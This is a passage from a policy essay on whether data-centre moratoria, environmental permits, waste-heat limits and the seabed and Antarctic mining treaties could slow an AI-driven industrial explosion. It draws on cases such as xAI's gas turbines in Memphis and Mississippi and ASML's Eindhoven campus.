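Other developers stay where they are and generate their own electricity. In Dublin, several turned to gas when the grid had no spare capacity. Soon after the Texas commission resumed work, it approved a $24 billion SpaceX data centre in the Rio Grande Valley, which will have 35 gas turbines producing about 750 MW. Refusing a grid connection would make little difference to such a project. Abbott's second pause could stop one because turbines need an air permit, so environmental law can restrict data centres that don't need a grid connection.

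Governments have encouraged this trend. In March 2026 technology companies signed pledges with the White House to buy, bring or build their own power so that other customers wouldn't pay for it. Ireland now requires data centres to have backup generation or storage as a condition of connecting to the grid. Both policies address the effect on the grid without limiting the amount of computing.

What happened to the other American projects is much less clear. At least 75 of them, worth about $130 billion, were blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, about as much as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch figures reported by Korolov. But the count combines cancelled projects with delayed ones, and it may include a company's move to the next county as a victory for local opponents.

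### The restricted share of world demand

The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres worldwide used about 485 TWh in 2025, less than 2% of all electricity. In November 2026 it projected about 1,000 TWh by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the growth. The table compares the restrictions with that increase of roughly 515 TWh. It assumes every data centre would run at full power all year, which overstates the restrictions' effect.

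| Projects | Power | Electricity a year | Share of the expected world increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's first quota | 80 MW | 0.7 TWh | 0.1% |
| US projects blocked or delayed, early 2026 | about 4 GW | 36 TWh | 7% |
| Requests waiting in New York | 12 GW | 105 TWh | 20% |
| Projects the Texas audit could delay | 49.8 GW | 436 TWh | 85% |

The 4 GW figure is a rough estimate that assumes the blocked projects cost as much per megawatt as SpaceX's. The large figures in the last two rows represent requests and possible delays, not lost computing. If every data centre in ERCOT's queue opened and ran continuously, they would use nearly eight times as much electricity as all the world's data centres did in 2025. Most of those projects will never be built, even without a moratorium, partly because developers often request connections in several places and build in only one.

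The restrictions have probably prevented only a few per cent of the world's growth in computing, and perhaps much less after accounting for projects that moved elsewhere. A national moratorium in the United States would slow growth more, because the country used about 45% of the world's data-centre electricity in 2024 and no other country could absorb that much growth quickly.

### Could these pauses slow AI?

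The main advantage of these limits is that governments can impose them now. New York's order took effect on the day Hochul signed it, whereas a chip treaty might take years to negotiate. The limits are also popular, and supporters of slower AI can ally with people who object to a substation or a water bill. Sanders told Long and Webb that only months earlier people had dismissed a moratorium as a "radical idea".

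Countries could also verify fairly easily that others were keeping to a construction pause. The United States and China could watch each other's large building sites by satellite, without needing to send inspectors inside or learn what the other's chips were doing. Small sites and sites disguised as warehouses would be harder to spot.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who helps lead his party's work on AI in the House, objects that a national moratorium would "hand AI over to China". This is a serious objection to a pause of many years, but it is less convincing against a short one, because Huawei is still far behind Nvidia. But if the United States stopped building data centres and kept exporting chips, other countries could install the chips, which is why the bill's export ban is so important.

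The larger gap in the state and local measures is that none of them limits how many chips TSMC makes or Nvidia sells. The International Energy Agency expects shortages of memory and chip packaging, as well as slow grid connections, to hold back data centres even without these measures. If chips are scarcer than sites, blocking one site only sends the chips to another. If sites are scarcer, companies could store chips during a pause and install them quickly afterwards, making up some of the delay.

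Existing data centres could also keep improving. Suppose, for illustration, that chips double the computing they do per watt every two years. An owner who replaced all the chips after four years would then get four times as much computing power from the same grid connection. The national bill might prevent this, since it bans upgrades as well as construction, but officials would have to decide whether replacing a worn-out chip with a better one counts as an upgrade. New York's order covers only construction and expansion.

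A pause can end quickly, as it did in Texas, where a letter started it and a notice ended it without a vote in the legislature. Announcing a pause can also speed up building for a while, as developers hurry to file applications before it starts or in a gap between two governors. A law that only Congress could repeal would be more durable, though much harder to pass.

The reasons politicians give also determine which concessions will satisfy them. If the complaint is about electricity bills, a company can offer to pay for the grid, and New York is already considering upfront payments from data centres. If it is about water, a company can install a different cooling system. An industrial explosion would make such offers cheaper, because robots could build the power stations and water plants. Voters who had opposed data centres to protect their bills might then not object to many more of them.

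## Environmental permits, and heat as a limit on energy use

A data centre that generates its own electricity can do without a grid connection, but its turbines still need an air permit. Factories, mines and power stations often need environmental approval too. Regulators and courts already enforce environmental laws and can penalise violations, so these laws could slow an industrial explosion before governments agreed on any new limit. However, governments can also exempt projects from these laws.

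### Environmental review in the United States

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of whatever they build, fund or permit. It doesn't apply to a private factory that needs no federal money, land or permit.

Under the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a federal agency first decides how much study a project needs. Routine projects get a "categorical exclusion" and need almost none. If the agency isn't sure whether the effects will be significant, it writes a short assessment. If it expects significant effects, it has to prepare an environmental impact statement. It announces the study, asks the public what to cover, publishes a draft, takes comments, publishes a final version and records its decision. NEPA doesn't forbid harmful projects, so the agency may approve one after studying the harm properly.

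Only about 1% of reviews involve a full impact statement, but those are slow. In 2020 the White House Council on Environmental Quality found that 1,276 statements had taken a median of 3.5 years and an average of 4.5. A quarter took more than six years. Congress set a two-year deadline in 2023, and by 2024 the median had fallen to a little over two years.

Lawsuits can add several more years. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting, studied 387 NEPA cases that reached the appeal courts between 2013 and 2022. On average, 4.2 years passed between the agency's decision and the end of the case. Agencies won about 80% of the time, so most of these lawsuits delayed projects without stopping them. Builders can keep working during a case unless a judge orders them to stop, but lenders may not want to fund a project that could lose its permit.

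The table applies these delays, in Binder's simplified model, to an economy productive enough to double every four months if builders never had to wait.

| Wait before a new factory can operate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 4 months |
| Five months | 7 months |
| Two years (the legal deadline) | 14 months |
| 4.5 years (average statement, 2010–2018) | 22 months |
| 8.7 years (average statement, then average appeal) | 34 months |

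The table probably overstates the effect of permits, because the model assumes machines stand idle during the wait. A company that applies before it buys anything ties up very little capital, and it can apply for ten sites at once, as developers already do with grid connections. Permits for a standard factory design might then delay growth once, at the start, without lowering the growth rate. They would matter more if designs changed so quickly that an approval was out of date before the factory opened. Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder gives a doubling time of roughly a year even under heavy regulation.

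### Exemptions for chip plants and data centres

The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered chipmakers federal subsidies, which meant their new plants could need a NEPA review. In October 2024 Congress exempted many of them, including subsidised plants where construction began by the end of that year. Micron's plant in New York, on a site with protected wetlands, still went through a full review. Micron announced the plant in October 2022 and broke ground in January 2026.

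In 2025 the Supreme Court made NEPA lawsuits harder to win. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah. An appeals court had rejected the government's 3,600-page review because it contained too little analysis of the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. All eight justices who heard the case voted to reverse that ruling. The majority held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, and that judges should defer to the agency's choices about what to cover.

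The danger in an industrial explosion comes from thousands of projects that support one another's growth. When an agency assesses a power line, it can now leave out the factories that the line will supply, and when it assesses a factory, it can leave out the robots that the factory will make. NEPA could still delay each project, but it gives judges little reason to consider whether the whole economy is growing too fast.

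Two months after the ruling, President Trump ordered agencies to find or create categorical exclusions for data centres that need more than 100 MW. The order also presumes that federal funding does not trigger NEPA review if it covers less than half of a project's cost. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that companies could build the non-emitting parts of a plant before getting an air permit.

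### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced in June 2024 that it would build a very large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and soon began installing gas turbines there. Most of what outsiders know about the first year comes from SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, whose lawyers represent the company's opponents. When SELC asked the county health department for the turbines' permits that August, the department found none.

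In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) hired a plane in April and photographed 35. The mayor replied that only 15 were running, so SELC flew over again with a thermal camera, which showed more than 30 giving off heat. Anyone with a small plane and a thermal camera could have made that check, which took less than a month.

In June 2025 the civil rights organisation NAACP sent xAI the 60-day warning that federal law requires before a citizen can sue a polluter. According to SELC, the company then removed every turbine that lacked a permit. The county approved the other 15 on 2 July and decided that "temporary" turbines needed no permit. A local board later dismissed an appeal against these decisions as moot.

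### The move to Mississippi

Two weeks after the county's approval, an xAI affiliate bought an old power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from the company's second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2. According to Scientific American, the grid couldn't supply enough electricity in time, so the company ran gas turbines in Mississippi and sent the power to Tennessee. That July, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines would be exempt from air permits (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The regulator considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than a year.

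The company installed 27 turbines between August and December 2025, according to the complaint the NAACP (2026) filed the following April. They could generate at least 495 MW and emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. Meanwhile, the EPA had revised its turbine rules and stated that even portable turbines need permits. The company kept adding turbines. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports 57 by June, and Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year* later reported 69.

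xAI also applied, in January 2026, for a permit to run 41 permanent turbines. Hundreds of residents came to the public hearing, and nobody spoke in favour. Mississippi issued the permit on 10 March, less than two months after the application and one week after an xAI official discussed the project at the White House, according to Wittenberg (2026), in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. The state's permit board upheld it after a two-day hearing in November, as Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, reports.

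The Justice Department sided with the company and tried to end the NAACP's lawsuit. On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the Clean Air Act gives the department no power to do so, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement by the NAACP's lawyers. Four days later, the department asked the court to declare that the case could not continue over its objection. It cited national security and the armed forces' use of Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

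On 30 October Brown refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources, and that citizens who sue polluters act on their own behalf and don't take over the president's job of enforcing the law. The company had relied on the state regulator's view, but Stan reports that Brown did not consider the court bound by it. If the Justice Department had won, any administration could have cancelled citizens' lawsuits against industries it favoured.

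These rulings let the case go ahead but don't shut the plant. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, has agreed with Mississippi to remove the temporary turbines between August 2026 and July 2027, and a permitted 1.2 GW plant will replace them. If the 69 turbines are about as large as the original 27, they can produce roughly as much power as the new plant. Environmental law may therefore make the electricity cleaner without reducing the computing it supports.

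The possible fines are also small for a company of this size. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year would cost at most $45 million, or 0.2% of the price of SpaceX's planned $24 billion data centre in Texas. If the court treated all 27 turbines as separate violations and imposed the maximum, the fines would total about $1.2 billion a year, which might deter a company.

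In a second dispute, Mississippi alleges that a subsidiary began building at Southaven without the necessary water permits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026). *Mississippi Today*'s report, reprinted as *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026), puts the possible fines at up to $6.1 million. Fines of that size may cost the company less than waiting for permits before building.

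### Nitrogen rules around ASML

The Netherlands has a stricter law, which can block a project outright. Farm animals, traffic and construction machinery release nitrogen compounds that settle on heaths and bogs and damage plants that need poor soil. European law requires a permit for a project that might significantly harm a protected "Natura 2000" site. In 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, struck down a national programme that had granted permits on the promise of future nitrogen cuts, which put about 18,000 building and infrastructure projects in doubt. In 2022 the court also ended an exemption for emissions during construction.

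ASML, the maker of EUV machines, wants to build a second campus in Eindhoven with room for up to 20,000 workers. The province received ASML's application for a nature permit on 17 October 2025, according to Provincie Noord-Brabant's *Omgevingsvergunning aangevraagd* (2025) ("Environmental Permit Requested"). The province had granted the permit by 11 March 2026, according to Roos's *ASML’s BIC expansion gets the final green light* (2026).

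The province used a rare exception, described in Particle.news' *Eindhoven Clears Way for ASML Campus With Zoning Vote*. It allows a harmful project if there is no alternative, an overriding public interest requires it, and the developer compensates for the damage. ASML's project must include new trees and improvements to a nearby nature area. According to IO+'s *ASML breaks ground on a 20,000-worker Eindhoven campus*, the province justified the permit by the company's global strategic importance, an argument that would be much harder for a housing developer or a pig farmer to make.

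Grid congestion is a separate problem from protecting the heaths, so a nature permit doesn't solve it. In 2022 TenneT, the national grid operator, announced that it had no room for new large users in the province. TenneT will extend a high-voltage station near the town of Best to supply the campus, and the government has set aside €2.5 billion for infrastructure, housing and the grid in the region.

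Nitrogen rules seem to have delayed ASML itself only a little. The company signed a letter of intent with Eindhoven in April 2024, and construction began 29 months later, on 8 September 2026, according to ASML (2026). The province took less than five of those months to decide on the permit, while the city was working on the zoning plan. ASML must have spent some time preparing the application, but neither the nitrogen rules nor the grid has stopped the project. The first employees should move in by early 2028.

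Two neighbours also lost a challenge to an expansion at the company's headquarters in nearby Veldhoven. The Council of State rejected their objections in 2024, according to Silicon UK's *ASML Veldhoven Expansion Gains Dutch Court Approval*.

### Residents can sue, but governments can grant exemptions

The great advantage of environmental law is that people outside government can enforce it. The NAACP could sue xAI without a new agency, an international treaty or the government's permission. Dutch environmental groups brought the 2019 case that halted so much building. A chip treaty would depend on what governments chose to inspect, whereas residents who can hear turbines at home will complain whatever their government thinks of AI.

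People who object to a project can complain only about the harms that the law covers. A quiet, clean factory full of robots and running on solar power might break no environmental rules. An industrial explosion would also make compliance cheaper, because robots could install filters, plant trees and restore wetlands.

Officials have also got around the rules for projects they considered important enough. Congress exempted chip plants, Mississippi exempted turbines on trailers, and Noord-Brabant found an overriding public interest in lithography. In an industrial explosion, a government would most need to restrain the chip and computing industries, which are also the most likely to get an exemption.

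### Would strict rules help authoritarian states?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian countries, being more willing to ignore environmental rules, could grow faster than democracies. If so, democracies that kept strict rules would fall behind.

Binder's figures support the worry. If two economies started at the same size and only one had to wait two years for new buildings, the other would be about 20 times as large after ten years. Reinvestment, the other advantage MacAskill and Moorhouse mention, matters less on these figures. An economy that reinvested everything and doubled every 14 months would be about six times as large after ten years as one that consumed half its output and doubled every 20 months.

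But the gap in environmental rules between democracies and China is probably smaller in the industries that matter most. Democracies have been quick to relax their rules for chips and data centres, and a visible Chinese lead would give them another reason to do so. China also limits its industrial growth, for example through its aluminium cap and energy targets.

The worry is more convincing for the rest of the economy. Besides chips, an industrial explosion needs machine tools, substations and roads, which rarely get special treatment. ASML got its nature permit quickly, but its workers still need homes, and Dutch housebuilders have to follow the ordinary nitrogen rules. A democracy could exempt its most famous companies and still fall behind because their suppliers were waiting for permits.

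National environmental law is not a dependable way to slow an AI-driven industrial explosion. If democracies keep waiving their rules, they won't slow down much, though they also won't lose much ground to authoritarian states. Strict enforcement would make losing ground a more serious worry. Only a limit that also bound the rival states would avoid this choice.

### Waste heat

Heat could be a reason for such a limit, because it would affect every country however clean its industry was. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. A chip warms the air around it, and even the light from a lamp warms the walls. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (TW) of energy (a terawatt is a thousand gigawatts). Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that this is about 0.04 watts per square metre when spread over the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have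 added warm the Earth by about 2.7 watts per square metre, so waste heat hardly matters to the global climate today.

Using a hundred times as much energy as today would release about 3.9 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface, close to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Energy use would take about 230 years to rise that far at 2% growth a year, but less than seven years if it doubled every year.

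Balbi and Lingam estimate the resulting warming from the balance between the energy that reaches the Earth and the energy that leaves it. For small changes, their formula is

ΔT / T₀ ≈ Q / ((1 − A) × S)

Here ΔT is the warming, T₀ is the present average temperature (about 288 degrees above absolute zero), and Q is the waste heat per square metre. S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, about 1,361 watts per square metre, and A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. If Q is 3.9 watts per square metre, the warming is about 1.2 °C. The table uses the full version of the formula, which also works for larger changes.

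| Energy use | Heat per square metre | Years of yearly doubling | Warming in the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW (today) | 0.04 W | 0 | 0.01 °C |
| 200 TW | 0.4 W | 3.3 | 0.1 °C |
| 2,000 TW | 3.9 W | 6.6 | 1.2 °C |
| 20,000 TW | 39 W | 10 | 11 °C |

The real warming would probably be greater than the model's estimate, because the model leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. For one scenario in the United States and western Europe, it gives 0.36 °C, while a detailed climate simulation gave 0.44–0.54 °C. The best estimate of the warming from doubling carbon dioxide, once the climate has fully adjusted, is about 3 °C. But the oceans would take decades to warm, so the temperature rise would lag well behind the building of the factories.

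Balbi and Lingam also calculate that energy use growing by about 1% a year could make a planet like Earth uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. That growth amounts to about 14 doublings, so an economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach the same level in about 14 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly warn that if nuclear fusion produced half as much power as the sunlight that falls on Earth, the planet would eventually warm by tens of degrees.

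Energy use might grow more slowly than output. If it grew only as fast as Binder expects electricity generation to grow, it would reach a hundred times today's level in about 15 years.

### Some sources add more heat than others

A nuclear reactor releases energy that would otherwise have stayed inside atoms, so all of it is extra heat. The same is true of coal and gas, which also add carbon dioxide. A typical nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so each watt of electricity adds about three watts of heat. The plant gives off two of them, and the third appears where people use the electricity.

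A solar power station in orbit would beam down energy from sunlight that would otherwise miss the Earth, so all the energy that reached the Earth would end up as extra heat. But the energy lost in making the beam would stay in space, so beamed power would add less heat per watt of electricity than nuclear power.

Solar panels on the ground are different because the sunlight was coming anyway. A field that absorbs sunlight turns it into heat on the spot. A panel turns some of it into electricity, which becomes heat somewhere else. The planet warms only because panels are usually darker than the ground and reflect less light back into space. Balbi and Lingam write this extra heat as

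Qₛ = P × (A − Aₛ) / (1 − Aₛ)

where P is the useful power and Aₛ the share of light that the panels reflect. If the Earth reflects 30% and the panels 10%, the extra heat is about 22% of the useful power.

That is a lower bound, because the formula treats all the light that panels absorb as useful power, and ordinary panels convert only about a fifth. Suppose a square metre of desert gets an average of 250 watts of sunlight and reflects 35% of it. A panel that reflects 10% absorbs 62.5 watts more than the bare ground would and produces 50 watts of electricity, so it adds 1.25 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. The next table compares the sources on similar rough assumptions.

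| Source | Extra heat per watt of electricity |
|---|---|
| Nuclear plant, one-third efficient | 3 W |
| Power beamed from orbit, with a receiver that is 80% efficient | 1.25 W |
| Solar panels on bright desert | 1.25 W |
| Solar panels on darker land that reflects 15% | 0.25 W |
| Solar panels on the sea | About zero |

Ground solar therefore doesn't always add the least heat. With today's panels, a bright desert is a poor site for limiting heat, despite its abundant sunlight. Panels twice as efficient would halve the figures for land. Balbi and Lingam caution that large solar farms can also warm or cool their regions in other ways, which scientists can't yet predict well. Wind, hydroelectric and tidal power may add no direct heat, but it isn't clear that they could supply an economy that kept growing exponentially.

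A shortage of land would also limit solar power. At 50 watts per square metre, panels producing 2,000 TW would cover 40 million square kilometres, more than a quarter of the world's land.

### What a limit on heat could do

A treaty could cap the heat that each country adds. It could count nuclear, fossil and beamed energy in full, but count only the extra sunlight that solar farms absorb. Inspectors can't measure a country's waste heat directly, so they would have to calculate it from fuel deliveries and electricity records, as they would under an electricity quota. A world limit of 200 TW would allow about 24 kilowatts per person, more than twice what the average American uses now. Poor countries could become rich under this limit, so it should be easier to accept than a freeze.

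Carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet for centuries, but a reactor stops adding waste heat when its operators switch it off, so governments that enforced a heat limit late could still undo much of the harm. Waste heat also warms industrial regions more than the rest of the world, so a country that broke the limit would suffer some of the damage itself. But it would keep all of the extra output and share the global warming with everyone else, as countries do now when they burn coal.

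The limit would also come too late to slow the early growth. An economy that used 200 TW and doubled its energy use every year would take more than three years to reach the cap, and by then it would be ten times as large. Governments worried about a sudden shift in the balance of power would need another limit long before that. Engineers might also find ways to cool the planet. The most obvious is to remove the greenhouse gases that people have added, but that would offset only 2.7 watts per square metre. An economy that had reached 2,000 TW would use up that offset in about nine months.

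Industry could escape the limit for longer by moving off Earth. A factory in orbit releases its heat into space, so a strict cap on Earth would give companies a strong reason to move their most energy-hungry work into orbit.

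## The deep seabed and Antarctica: two resource frontiers held back by treaty

Before industry moves into orbit, it could expand into parts of the Earth outside any country's accepted territory. The deep seabed and the rock under Antarctica's ice both contain minerals that nobody has mined commercially. Treaties restrict mining in both places. Negotiators wrote a production ceiling for the seabed but removed it before it took effect, and they banned mining in Antarctica.

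### Common heritage and the International Seabed Authority

Scientists on the British ship HMS Challenger found the first polymetallic nodules in 1873. These lumps of rock, often the size of a potato, lie on the deep seabed and contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The nodules in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, may hold about 270 million tonnes of nickel. That would last roughly 70 years at today's rate of mining, but only about six years if nickel use doubled every year.

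Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its minerals are the "common heritage of humankind", a phrase closely paralleled in the 1979 Moon Agreement. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), this means that no state can claim any part of this seabed, mining there has to benefit everyone, and countries must share the proceeds fairly, with particular attention to developing countries' needs.

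The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, manages these minerals for its more than 170 member countries. A company needs sponsorship from a member country and a contract approved by the Authority's 36-member Council. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Each contract gives a company the sole right to explore an area but doesn't allow commercial mining. The Authority also reserves some areas for developing countries and for the Enterprise, its own mining company, which is not yet operating.

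### How the production ceiling would have worked

Developing countries that mined nickel, copper and cobalt on land feared that large supplies of metal from the seabed would ruin their export earnings. The United Nations paper *Possible impact of the convention, with special reference to article 151* (1982) reports estimates that the first seabed mines might be allowed to produce between 150,000 and 350,000 tons of nickel a year. A later United Nations paper (1989), written for the planners of the International Seabed Authority, argued that a sudden new supply could also hurt seabed miners and their customers, so some limit was necessary until the market adjusted.

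Article 151 of the convention, reproduced in IMOA's *Section 3. Development of Resources of the Area*, therefore tied seabed production to growth in the world's nickel consumption:

ceiling = (N₁ − N₀) + 0.6 × (N − N₁)

The limit would have applied for up to 25 years, starting five years before the first commercial mine opened. N₀ is world nickel consumption in the year before that period began, N₁ is consumption in the year before the first mine opened, and N is consumption in the year for which a company wants permission to produce. Seabed miners could therefore have supplied an amount equal to five years' growth in demand, plus 60% of growth after that.

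Suppose, using invented figures, that the first mine opens in 2030, so N₀ is consumption in 2024. If N₀ is one million tonnes and consumption grows by 4% a year, N₁ is about 1,217,000 tonnes.

| Year | World nickel consumption (tonnes) | Seabed ceiling (tonnes) | Ceiling as a share of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1,265,000 | 246,000 | 19% |
| 2035 | 1,539,000 | 410,000 | 27% |
| 2040 | 1,873,000 | 610,000 | 33% |

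A company would have told the Authority how much nickel it planned to produce each year. The Authority would have had to approve the plan unless it took the total above the ceiling. The first 38,000 tonnes were reserved for the Enterprise, and the Authority could not authorise any operation to produce more than 46,500 tonnes a year. In the example, that leaves room in 2030 for four operations of the largest size and one smaller one. Officials would have needed to count only nickel, because nodules contain all four metals and limiting one limits the others. At the grades and recovery rates engineers expected in 1982, producing 46,500 tonnes of nickel would require about four million tonnes of nodules.

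This ceiling would have protected mines on land but done little to limit the world's use of nickel, because it rose with demand. It might have slowed seabed mining briefly during an industrial explosion, because officials would have calculated consumption from a trend line fitted to the previous 15 years, which would lag behind a sudden boom. After ten years of 4% growth and five yearly doublings, the line would show consumption at less than a third of its true level. But the ceiling would still have grown without limit. A ceiling meant to slow industry would have to be a fixed tonnage, or grow at a fixed rate.

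### Why industrial countries objected

The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the convention. The Reagan administration objected that the ceiling could stop American companies from mining even when customers wanted the metal. It also opposed rules that would make companies sell their technology to the Enterprise. Another objection was that, about 20 years after mining began, three-quarters of the members could change the mining system and bind everyone else.

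By the early 1990s the convention was about to enter into force with hardly any industrial countries as members. Metal prices were low and seabed mining looked decades away, so developing countries gave up little by compromising. Under the 1994 agreement on seabed mining, the paragraphs of Article 151 that contained the ceiling "shall not apply" (ChanRobles Virtual Law Library). Negotiators also dropped the compulsory sale of technology. Where the agreement and the convention conflict, the agreement prevails (International Seabed Authority, 2025).

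Countries adopted the agreement in July 1994, less than four months before the convention entered into force, so the ceiling never restricted any mine. Most industrial countries then joined. The US Senate has never approved the convention, even though the concessions were largely meant for the United States. In July 2026 the Authority's members elected Italy to its Council on the understanding that Italy would give up the seat if the United States joined.

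### The unfinished mining code

Companies can't yet mine under the Authority's rules because it has adopted regulations for exploring three kinds of mineral deposit but none for extracting them, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026). The Authority began drafting a mining code in 2014 and has repeatedly missed its deadlines. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that members will not adopt the code in 2026 and will resume talks in March 2027. They still disagree about how to share the proceeds and whether the code should cover only nodules. Some also want a fund to compensate countries that mine on land, which would address the problem the production ceiling was meant to solve.

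By the end of July 2026, 46 countries had called for a moratorium or a "precautionary pause" until scientists know more about the damage mining could do. They haven't won a formal ban, and the current delay is fragile. In 2021 Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors one of the contractors, used a clause in the 1994 agreement that gave the Authority two years to finish the code. That deadline passed in 2023, so a company can now apply to mine without a code. No company has applied, and members dispute what the Authority would have to do if one did.

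The Authority has a right to inspect mining installations, but its recent check on contractors relied on their own answers. In January 2026 its secretary-general asked all 21 contractors whether anything might have put them in breach of their obligations, and all of them said no.

### The Metals Company goes to Washington

Subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, hold exploration contracts from the Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. In March 2025 the company announced that an American subsidiary would ask the US government, rather than the Authority, for permission to mine. On 24 April President Trump ordered agencies to speed up seabed mining permits, including permits for international waters. The legal basis is a 1980 American law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license American companies.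 The Authority's secretary-general has called any mining outside the convention a violation of international law.

NOAA has since certified that the company's application for an exploration licence is complete enough to proceed. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September 2026, arguing that the agency had failed to release documents the public was entitled to see, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December on both the licence and a permit for commercial mining, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

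Other companies have followed. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the areas that companies hold or have requested under American law now total about half the area the Authority has designated for mining, according to a Mongabay analysis in The Maritime Executive, *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026). Companies filed most of these applications within a year and a half, whereas the Authority has been issuing exploration contracts for 25 years. Some requests overlap each other, and others cover about 80,000 square kilometres the Authority has reserved for the Enterprise.

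The Authority has responded slowly. In July 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether The Metals Company's subsidiaries were still honouring their contracts. The subsidiaries challenged the inquiry before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a court set up under the convention. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes this as the chamber's first contentious case. On 18 July 2026 the chamber let the inquiry continue but told the Authority to explain its procedures to the companies. The Council then gave its technical commission until the end of the July 2027 session, two years after the inquiry opened, to provide that explanation.

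In the same month, the Council extended the Nauru-sponsored contract for five years. The subsidiary had met the formal criteria, and many members wanted to keep the extension separate from the inquiry. But Greenpeace pointed out that data gathered under the Authority's contracts had gone into the American application. The company can now keep its rights under the Authority's system while it tries to mine many of the same areas under the American one.

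### The Antarctic minerals convention that failed

Governments came close to adopting a licensing system for mining in Antarctica before they chose to ban it. Seven countries claim parts of the continent, and most others don't recognise the claims. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty set this dispute aside and reserved the continent for peaceful purposes, but it didn't mention mining.

The countries with voting rights under the treaty, called consultative parties, spent most of the 1980s negotiating rules for mineral extraction. They wanted to agree on them before anyone found a valuable deposit and a dispute began over who owned it. In June 1988 they adopted the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities. Companies could have prospected without prior international approval, but a commission would have had to agree by consensus to open an area for exploration. A smaller committee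 would then have approved each project.

This convention could not enter into force without the countries that claimed Antarctic territory, and two of them, Australia and France, rejected it in 1989. A ship had sunk off the Antarctic Peninsula that January and leaked fuel, and the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska two months later. Voters could easily imagine a similar accident harming Antarctic wildlife. Both governments proposed protecting the continent instead, and other countries agreed within two years.

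### The mining ban and what happens in 2048

The consultative parties signed the Madrid Protocol in October 1991, and it entered into force on 14 January 1998. Article 7, a single sentence, bans all activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. The ban has no expiry date, although many people believe it ends in 2048.

Until 14 January 2048, the parties can change the protocol only if every consultative party agrees. From that date, any consultative party can call a conference to review it. A change would need the support of a majority of all the parties, including at least 20 of the 26 countries that were consultative parties in 1991. To take effect, it would then need ratification by three-quarters of the current consultative parties, including all 26. The mining ban would also stay in place until binding rules for mining were in force.

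A country that wanted to mine could still leave eventually. If the conference adopted a change that had not taken effect within three years, any party could announce its withdrawal, which would become final two years later. Even if the conference voted in early 2048, no country could leave by this route before 2053. To use it, a country would first have to persuade at least 19 others to vote for a change.

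### Inspections without penalties

Any consultative party can send observers to any station, ship or piece of equipment in Antarctica at any time, without the owner's permission. The United States inspected Soviet bases this way during the Cold War. The Antarctic system is stronger than MIRI's draft treaty, which would give the United States and China a veto over inspections of their own sites. Governments can probably accept unannounced inspections in Antarctica because they keep few secrets there. They would find it much harder to let rivals inspect a chip plant at home without warning.

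Inspectors would easily notice a mine, but they can't always tell prospecting from science. Seismic surveys, for example, can reveal both how the seabed formed and where there might be oil. A Russian state company has carried out such surveys in Antarctic waters, and Russia describes the work as research, which the protocol allows.

The penalties for breaking Antarctic rules are weak because no Antarctic body can fine a government, seize equipment or restrict trade. Inspectors publish reports, and other governments can complain at the treaty's yearly meetings or take a dispute over the mining ban to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. Each country is responsible for prosecuting its own citizens and companies.

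### Was it law or economics?

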